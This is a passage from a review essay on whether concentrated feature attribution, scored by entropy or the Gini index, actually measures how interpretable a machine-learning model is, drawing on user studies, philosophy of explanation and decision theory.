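Random scores did better than ridge regression on the larger set of features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who learned nothing from the scores picked the model with the smaller displayed error, which was right in six of the ten pairs. If an explanation conveys very little, its length can hardly matter, so finding no effect of length is weak evidence against short lists. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that simple models are always easier to judge, because ridge regression, the simplest method in the study, performed worst on one set of features and, after the researchers adjusted for other differences, best on the other.

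### What people say they prefer

Preference is easier to measure than performance, and it depends heavily on the situation. Tania Lombrozo's 2007 experiments, reviewed in *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024), are often cited for the claim that people like simple explanations. Participants diagnosed aliens whose symptoms could come from one disease or several. They generally favoured the single disease when they didn't know how common each disease was.

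This preference is reasonable up to a point. Suppose one disease affects one alien in 1,000, and two others each affect one in 100 independently. Only one alien in 10,000 has both of the others, so the single disease is more likely. But if the two others each affect one in 20, one alien in 400 has both, and the pair is more likely. People did respond to such figures, though their preference for one cause didn't disappear entirely.

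Later studies in the same review found that people often prefer explanations with more causes. Zemla and colleagues collected real explanations from websites such as Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" and found that those with more causal mechanisms got higher ratings. They suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. Lim and Oppenheimer found that people were generally more satisfied with complex explanations, especially for complex events. Johnson and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They propose that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence.

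People's judgements of machine-learning rules show a similar pattern. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2020), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim reviewed the psychological evidence and collected about 3,000 judgements of how plausible rules were. They found no strong preference for short rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some subject areas. They connected this to errors in reasoning such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed statement to be more probable than a less detailed one that it implies. A rule with an extra condition can therefore seem more convincing without being more accurate.

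Blom and colleagues also ran their own study, using a system that reasons in logical steps about events such as illegal fishing or thick fog. They shortened its explanations by removing three kinds of content: repeated facts and trivial logical steps, the rules that connect facts to conclusions, and background knowledge. Participants rated pairs of longer and shorter explanations for the same conclusion on questions such as whether they understood the prediction and whether the explanation was satisfying. After removing careless responses, the researchers analysed ratings from 111 people. Five people with a defence background took a separate version of the study.

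Participants generally rated the longer explanation higher, but the type of content mattered:

- **Repeated facts and trivial steps** added nothing. About 65% of people thought the longer version contained no additional helpful information.
- **Background knowledge** had mixed effects. Participants dismissed the statement that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25 as common sense, but some valued a note on humidity in a forecast of asthma caused by thunderstorms.
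- **Connecting rules** were often welcome. One participant said that without them the explanation of the fog was disjointed.

The researchers conclude that coherence, meaning how well the causes in an explanation fit together, matters more to people than the number of causes. Their threshold for statistical significance was lenient (p < 0.1), and they measured satisfaction rather than whether people could use the explanations. If the finding also applies to attributions, a list of top features has a weakness at any length, because it doesn't include rules that connect the features.

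Few people choose the shortest explanation when they can see how much accuracy it loses. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants how many of the model's predictions an explanation would match with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and asked which length they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%), 32 (21%) and 64 (6%), which leaves about 12% for 4. Some participants said they looked for the point where extra concepts stopped adding much accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that developers looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

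### Does low entropy match what people call simple?

Entropy complexity is meant as a proxy for how hard an explanation is to understand. In *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, a workshop paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues tested it on explanations of 24 BERT language models of many sizes. Three people compared pairs of explanations for sentences from film reviews and judged which gave weight to fewer words, which stressed the words they would have paid attention to, and which was easier to understand.

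| Question | Correlation with entropy | Agreement between pairs of people |
|---|---|---|
| Gives weight to fewer words | −0.63 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Stresses the right words | −0.36 | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Easier to make sense of | −0.22 | 0.23 to 0.32 |

A negative correlation means that people tended to choose the explanation with the lower entropy. Entropy therefore predicted fairly well which explanation people would find shorter, but it was poor at predicting which one would make more sense to them. The judges also agreed with one another about brevity but hardly about sense, which limits how well any formula could predict their answers about sense. These figures are rough because there were only three judges, but they address whether the entropy formula matches how people think of complexity, which Subhash and colleagues had left open.

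Sinha and colleagues also found that explanations with lower entropy were usually closer to the words people had marked as their reasons for calling a post hateful. The correlation averaged 0.70 with the strictest way of combining three people's markings. But they also found significant correlations when they replaced the explanations with random baselines, so part of the match has nothing to do with what the models had learned. In the abstract of *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, they write cautiously that simpler explanations "need not align with human rationales".

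A short, low-entropy explanation also doesn't show that a case was clear-cut. The researchers used pairs of sentences for which many people had judged whether one followed from the other, and they expected more complex explanations where people disagreed. They found no meaningful relationship between complexity and disagreement for 67 of 72 classifiers, and the correlation was at most 0.12 for the other five.

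Their comparison of models is the most relevant to ranking A and B. On all four datasets, the best classifier had more complex explanations than the worst one, by 0.30 to 0.74 standard deviations, which is a small to fairly large gap. Someone who chose among these models by entropy alone would have tended to pick a less accurate one. This doesn't prove that simplifying a model's explanations harms its performance, because the models also differed in size and in other ways.

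Sinha and colleagues advise against optimising explanations for simplicity, but researchers still use measures of simplicity to evaluate them. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers, scores the conciseness of explanations with both entropy and the Gini index.

### Inputs in the thousands

Short explanations are most attractive for models with hundreds or thousands of inputs, but these experiments hardly covered such models. The flats had eight features, the Airbnb explanations showed at most 19, and the pictures came with at most 32 concepts to tick. The film reviews had more inputs, but people read words as language, which they can't do with a thousand genes or columns of financial data.

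A reader would see only the top of the list for model A or B, not all 1,000 features. With the even split assumed earlier, ten features cover just over 90% of the attribution in A and 3% in B. The studies did not test whether people with A's list can predict A better than people with B's list can predict B, or whether readers of B's list would realise how much is missing. If they didn't, they might feel they understood both models equally well.

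Results from small models could mislead about larger ones in either direction. People who saw eight weights may have done badly because they tried to use all of them. With 1,000, they would probably look only at the largest, which could make a long list less harmful than the flats experiment suggests, or could make its readers overconfident. Practice might also matter, because most participants were members of the public who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. A doctor who uses the same model every day could come to know 40 features well.

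Baer and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment but setting the sparsity of explanations, rather than their correctness, at exact levels and measuring how well people predict the output. This would be fairly easy with explanations of a single model but harder with different models, because a change in training that concentrates a model's attribution often changes its accuracy too, and may change how its features interact.

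## Which accounts of interpretability give concentration a place?

None of the main accounts of interpretability defines it as concentrated attribution. Some include simplicity among several requirements, and a concentration score might measure that one requirement. In others, short explanations matter only as a means to another goal, such as understanding a model or making a good decision.

### One word for several properties

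Lipton argues that researchers use "interpretability" for several distinct properties. Some concern transparency, or whether a person can follow how the model works. Others concern post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. The last column of the table applies these distinctions to concentration.

| Property | What it requires | Role of concentration |
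|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole model in reasonable time | Useful if the person can ignore the minor features |
| Decomposability | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning | Irrelevant |
| Algorithmic transparency | Experts know how training behaves, for example that it reaches a unique solution | Irrelevant |
| Post-hoc explanation | The explanation achieves a stated purpose | Depends on the purpose |

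Lipton connects simulatability with the common claim that sparse linear models, which have many weights of exactly zero, are more interpretable than dense ones. If model A is linear and uses all 1,000 inputs, it is dense. A person could simulate it in reasonable time only by dropping the 995 minor terms and accepting some error.

A model's size can also differ greatly from the work needed for one prediction, and Lipton suggests treating these as two kinds of simulatability. The insurer's postcode table has 1,000 entries, but pricing a policy takes a single look-up. Its perfect concentration score therefore fits the work per prediction but is badly misleading about the table's size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* keeps decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, but a tree with at most five questions per case can still contain 31 in all. Anyone can count these questions directly,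 without an explainer or a concentration score.

Lipton also distinguishes the reasons people want interpretability, including trust, fairness and safe use in new conditions. In one example, from Caruana and colleagues, a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needed treatment would have endangered them. If 5% of the patients have asthma, then in an additive model asthma gets less than a fifth of the global attribution of an equally strong factor that half of the patients have. A short list of the features with the most global attribution could therefore easily omit asthma, even though it is the feature that makes the model dangerous.

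The philosopher Maya Krishnan is more sceptical. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, groups Krishnan with Lipton among those who think there are many kinds of interpretability. But Krishnan also argues that the word is too imprecise to help with the problems that made people want interpretable models, and that we should work on those problems directly. For example, a lender worried about sex discrimination can change the applicant's sex in the data, run the model again, and compare approval rates between men and women with similar finances. This doesn't require a list of features, so it doesn't matter how many features carry most of the attribution.

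In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similarly practical view of medicine, arguing that a model's opacity is a problem to the extent that it could undermine two purposes: getting models to work beyond their training data, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. On this view, concentration would matter only if it improved one of these.

People who pursue aims directly can test only for problems they have thought of. Lipton points out that people demand interpretability partly because some aims, such as ethics and legality, are hard to express as a number that a computer can optimise. Nobody would have tested how the pneumonia model handled asthma without first suspecting a problem. A model that people can read may reveal faults that nobody was looking for, which is a good reason to keep some notion of interpretability. Short lists are likely to leave such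 faults out, so this isn't a good reason to prefer them.

### Understanding and what-if questions

Another group of philosophers defines interpretability through understanding. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers can't say whether an explanation has succeeded until they know what it means to understand a model. Páez gives the example of someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand why, because they can't answer what-if questions, such as what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

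Páez holds that methods such as LIME, which use only how inputs and decisions vary together, give "functional" understanding. This doesn't include how the model gets from inputs to decisions, so people can't judge whether the patterns it uses will still hold when the data change. A reader who has only a list of top features is in much the same position. Páez prefers interpretative models, which approximate the original with something simpler, such as a linear formula or a small tree. A good one fits the original closely, comes with a clear statement of where it fails, and is easy for its intended users to follow.

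Concentration can help with the last of these. If a five-term formula approximates model A well, people can use it to answer questions about cases they have never seen. But they would be using the formula's weights or curves, which a list of attributions doesn't contain.

Páez is less convincing about experimentation. Early in the paper, Páez describes adjusting a lever or an input and watching the effects as a way to begin understanding a system, and treats being able to steer a system into new states as a sign of understanding. Later, Páez dismisses the same activity with machine-learning models as supporting only weak generalisations. How weak they are surely depends on how much of the model's behaviour someone can cover. If five features matter and each has two settings, 32 runs cover every combination, whereas 300 such features have more than 10^90 combinations. Concentration could therefore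 make a model much easier to learn about by trial and error, provided that the minor features don't change how the main ones work.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) summarises a less demanding standard from Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz. To have what philosophers call objectual understanding of a subject, a person typically needs to know about the things in it and grasp the connections among them. These connections can be probabilistic, and understanding comes in degrees. By this standard, a list of attributions offers some understanding of a model, because it connects each feature with the output, but not the features with one another. A shorter list may be easier to take in, but it doesn't add the missing connections.

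### Simplicity among other requirements

David Watson and Luciano Floridi require an explanation to be accurate, simple and relevant. Of the accounts considered here, theirs comes closest to making concentration part of what a good explanation is, because a concentration score could measure simplicity. But a concentrated explanation could still fail the other two requirements. The explainer that always chooses age would give simple but usually inaccurate explanations. If age really was the main reason for refusing a loan, its explanation would be accurate and simple, but irrelevant to an applicant who wanted to know what to change.

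Philosophers and psychologists have proposed many more requirements. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) lists 22 of them, including simplicity. In this literature, one explanation is simpler than another if it explains the same facts with fewer concepts or rules. That definition works for comparing two explanations of one model, but it doesn't obviously apply to models A and B, because an explanation of A accounts for different facts than an explanation of B.

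Zukerman's list also includes conservativeness, which is how much an explanation makes an outcome less surprising. For a machine-learning model, this can mean explaining why a feature that seems important had no effect. Someone with a high income who is refused a loan may mainly want to know why the income didn't help. Income would have little or no attribution, so a list of the top features would omit it. There are likely to be more such features when attribution is more concentrated.

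Another family of virtues concerns coverage. Zukerman gives an example in which a model rates a car as acceptable because it has four doors and a large boot. The explanation also includes the fact that the model accepts 70 of the 80 cars with both features. This makes the explanation longer, but it shows the reader how often those two features are enough, which no attribution share does. People in an experiment Zukerman reviews liked such explanations about as much as conservative ones.

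Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue that complexity doesn't by itself prevent explanation. They draw on traditional theories such as the deductive-nomological one, in which an explanation derives an event from general laws and particular facts. A model's output can likewise be derived from its rule and a particular input. The derivation is just as valid with 1,000 steps as with five, so B is as explainable as A, and concentration doesn't affect whether an explanation exists.

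Räz is not persuaded that fitting this pattern shows much, because philosophers already know of poor explanations that fit it. Räz also considers answering "why did the model give this output?" by citing the entire model, its training and its data. The answer would be true, but Räz denies that it would be an explanation, because nobody could grasp it. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation". Concentration may help if someone has to be able to follow an explanation, but it has no role if the explanation only has to be correct.

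### When leaving something out is legitimate

An explanation that people can follow usually has to leave out or distort some facts. Räz holds that a good explanation must be both graspable and factual, and that these requirements are in tension. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin conclude that simplified explanations of complex models are wrong by design, and that we should use simpler models instead. The best reply is that science also relies on idealisations, which are deliberate distortions that make something easier to understand.

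*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) begins with two examples of simplifying assumptions. The ideal gas law assumes that particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so the law still explains how a gas behaves. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that assumed, to simplify the calculations, that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km. Nitrogen from farms could travel much further, so the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The institute later removed the assumption.

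Both models contain falsehoods. Sullivan uses a theory on which an idealisation succeeds if it distorts only things that make no difference to what it is meant to explain. She reports that Will Fleisher has used this theory to defend feature-importance methods. Fleisher holds that LIME works like an idealised scientific model, because it simplifies the original model, picks out the features that make a difference, and focuses on one pattern in the model's behaviour. On this view, LIME's inaccuracies are no more of an objection to it than the gas law's inaccuracies are to the gas law.

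This is the strongest philosophical support for naming five of A's features and leaving out 995, but it applies only if the omitted features make no difference. Physicists can check a similar assumption for gases by writing the behaviour of a real gas as a long sum, in which each extra term makes the description more accurate. At low pressure the extra terms shrink towards nothing, so the simple law is safe to use, but at high pressure they don't, and physicists use a different law. The equivalent check for A would be to restore the omitted features a few at a time and see whether the answer changes. Batterman and Rice's standard for minimal models would also require this check.

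Whether a feature with a small share of the attribution changes the answer depends on the question, even for the same person and model. The refused applicant in the earlier lending example scored 66 and needed 100. Years at address made up only 4% of the applicant's shortfall from the average, so it doesn't affect which factor lowered the score most. But the applicant might instead ask what would lead to approval, and plan to bring payment history and length of credit history up to average. This would add 25 and 8 points, for a score of 99. Bringing years at address up to average as well would add 2 points and raise the score to 101, so a feature with a 4% share would decide the outcome. Someone who asks whether the lender uses addresses at all also needs to know about this feature, regardless of its share.

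Sullivan accepts the comparison with science but not Fleisher's favourable verdict, and concludes that leading feature-importance methods often fail as idealisations. The analysis is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often they fail in practice. A concentration score can't show whether a method fails as an idealisation either, because the score is the same whatever someone asks about the model.

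An idealisation can mislead people who don't know that it is one. At minimum, Räz requires that it be labelled as an idealisation, and *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly defends explanations that are rigorously tested and openly presented as approximations. Räz warns that labels often disappear when later authors repeat a result. Labels also create a dilemma for laypeople. A short account may mislead them if nobody explains how it departs from the full one, but explaining this may make it as overwhelming as the original. Räz suggests giving them the short account together with an expert who can explain the gap as far as their purposes require, which would work but is expensive. For A, a partial remedy is to state that the 995 unnamed features hold 10% of the attribution. For B, one would have to state that about 98% lies outside the top five.

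### What the model's features say about the world

Scientists often want to explain a model so that they can learn about what it predicts. A model might predict a disease well and have a short list of important genes. Oh and Jin argue that this doesn't show that those genes cause the disease, even if the model never makes a mistake and the explanation describes it perfectly. An accurate model's predictions match the outcomes, and a faithful explanation matches the model, but the model can still reach its predictions by a different process from the one that produces the outcomes.

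The two mortgage models from the discussion of explainers illustrate this. M outputs 1 for anyone with a mortgage, and N outputs 1 for anyone who has a mortgage and owns a home. They agree on every real customer, because no customer has a mortgage without owning a home. Suppose the outcome depends on both facts. M would still predict it perfectly, and a faithful explanation of M would give the mortgage 100% of the attribution. That explanation would be shorter than one of N, but it would be wrong about what the outcome depends on, and more data of the same kind couldn't reveal the error.

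Oh and Jin accept that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but only with outside support, such as an established theory, evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or an experiment. A concentrated model is a more convenient source of hypotheses, because a laboratory can test five genes more easily than 300, but concentration doesn't make those hypotheses more likely to be true. The argument doesn't affect people who only want to know about the model itself, such as an auditor or a rejected applicant.

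### Simple for which task?

If the right simplification depends on the question, interpretability may too. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim made an influential case for this in 2017. They distinguished three kinds of test: real users performing real tasks, ordinary people performing simplified tasks, and formal scores that involve no people. They recommended formal scores mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated. A concentration score is a formal score, and researchers have mostly used it without that validation.

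Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. They ask how precisely a study describes an action someone could take, and how well it shows that the action works. They also object to comparing explanation methods only with each other. If the aim is to change how a model behaves, for example, researchers should also compare a method with rewording the instructions or retraining the model. The same objection applies to tables that rank explainers by entropy or the Gini index, because the explainer that ranks first may still be useless.

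Different people also need different things from an explanation. The table's first two columns come from Orgad and colleagues, and the third applies them to short lists of features.

| Audience | What they need | How a short list is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| End users | A high-level reason in ordinary terms | Well, if the features are familiar |
| Domain experts, such as doctors | Explanations tied to the features of their field | Well only if the features are clinical ones and not pixels |
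| Engineers who deploy a model | Explanations of its errors | Badly, if the errors involve rare features |
| Policymakers and auditors | Summaries of the whole system | Badly, if the list omits a forbidden feature |

On a task-relative view, whether one model is simpler to explain than another depends on who the explanation is for and what they will do with it. Concentration is useful for some tasks and harmful for others. This fits an experiment in which Nofshin and colleagues found that sparse lists did badly at revealing whether a model used a forbidden measurement.

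Orgad and colleagues don't expect every study to lead to immediate action, and they acknowledge the argument that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. These points support exploratory research, but not the claim that a particular score already measures interpretability.

### What an explanation is worth in a decision

"Useful for a task" can be almost as vague as "interpretable". In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman complains that researchers often choose a task without working out how well anyone could possibly do it. If an explanation then fails to help, the method may be poor, or the task may have left no room for improvement. Some studies also tell participants to aim for one goal and then score them on another.

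Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to make such tasks precise. A decision problem has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a payoff u for each combination of action and state, and a signal, which is the information the person sees. The value of the signal is the improvement it allows in the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker:

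value = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | signal) ] − maxₐ E(u(a, s))

The first term is the average payoff from choosing the best action a after seeing the signal, while the state s is still uncertain. The second is the payoff from choosing the best action without seeing the signal.

One of their examples is a doctor's decision about a biopsy. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy has a fixed payoff in between. To apply this to concentration, suppose the patient's risk starts at 0.40. A major marker raises it by 0.30 if positive and lowers it by 0.30 if negative, and a minor marker raises or lowers it by 0.05 in the same way. Each marker is positive in half the patients, independently of the other. The major marker always has 86% of the attribution. The table shows the doctor's best average payoff.

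| Payoff for no biopsy | Neither marker known | Major marker known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.7275 |

In the first row, the doctor should do a biopsy whenever the risk is above 0.50. The major marker is enough to decide this, so leaving out the minor one makes no difference. In the second row, the threshold is 0.72. A positive major marker raises the risk only to 0.70, so knowing that marker alone doesn't help. Both markers together identify the quarter of patients whose risk is 0.75. The gain is small, but all of it depends on knowing a feature with 14% of the attribution. The model and its attributions are the same in both rows, so no concentration score could distinguish the rows.

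Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's input and output gains nothing from an explanation based only on those two things, because the decision-maker could have worked it out alone. Such explanations therefore help people only because people reason imperfectly. If so, the benefit of a shorter explanation comes entirely from the reader's limits, and a formula that contains only attribution shares includes no information about the reader.

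The proof is less relevant to someone comparing two models whose inner workings are unknown. Two models, such as M and N, can give the same output for the same input and still have different attributions. An explanation may then help even an ideal auditor tell which model produced the output.

One of the paper's demonstrations is an audit of this kind that varies the number of features shown. Guo and colleagues trained one model on data with toxic comments and another on data without them. An auditor had to decide which kind of data a model had seen, using the model's one to five most important sparse-autoencoder features. For an ideal auditor, the value of the explanation stopped rising at three features. The actual auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. One or two features did not improve its accuracy, but three improved it by 2 percentage points, four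 by 3 and five by 4. A longer explanation can therefore help an imperfect reader even when a shorter one contains everything a perfect reader needs. The improvements are small, though, and people might behave differently.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with which words the model used. Without a random control, researchers comparing short and long explanations could easily mistake an effect of the highlighting itself for an effect of the explanation's content.

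### What would validate a concentration score?

Using concentration to measure interpretability raises the problem of construct validity, which is whether a score measures what its users say it does. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests because they can't observe intelligence directly, so they look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid. The table applies these kinds of evidence to concentration.

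| Evidence needed | What exists |
|---|---|
| A clear statement of the property | Simulatability is the best candidate, but users of the scores seldom name it |
| Agreement with other measures of the same property | Entropy, the Gini index and threshold counts agree moderately with each other, but hardly at all with effective complexity |
| Stability under irrelevant changes | Weak: scores change with the explainer, its baseline and the division of data into columns |
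| Prediction of what people can do with different models | Mostly missing, especially for models with thousands of inputs |
| An effect on people when only concentration changes | Indirect: removing six of eight features from a linear model made its output easier to guess |

The fourth kind of evidence matters most. The results of Sinha and colleagues suggest that entropy is a reasonable measure of how short an explanation seems to people. They only weakly support treating it as a measure of understanding, because three judges' opinions can't show what people are able to do.

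Researchers already have ways to test what a person can work out about a model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard way to measure simulatability, and measures it with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. It measures decomposability separately, by asking how the formula behaves as one variable changes over a range of values. This separation is sensible because a person might be able to calculate an output without being able to say whether it would rise or fall when a variable changes. A concentration score could predict one ability and not the other.

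To study concentration convincingly, researchers would ask people such questions about many models with similar accuracy but widely varying concentration, and show them equally faithful explanations of each model. They would also measure interactions and the shapes of the effects, then check whether concentration still predicted correct answers among models that were alike in those respects. They should also compare concentration with a plain count of features, because the more elaborate formulas would be unnecessary if the count predicted people's answers just as well.

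A result found with one audience might not hold for another, since doctors and loan applicants bring different knowledge to the same list. It might also stop holding once developers aim for a good score. They could merge columns or square the attributions, which would improve the score without making the model easier to understand. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the study on models whose developers had tried to score well.
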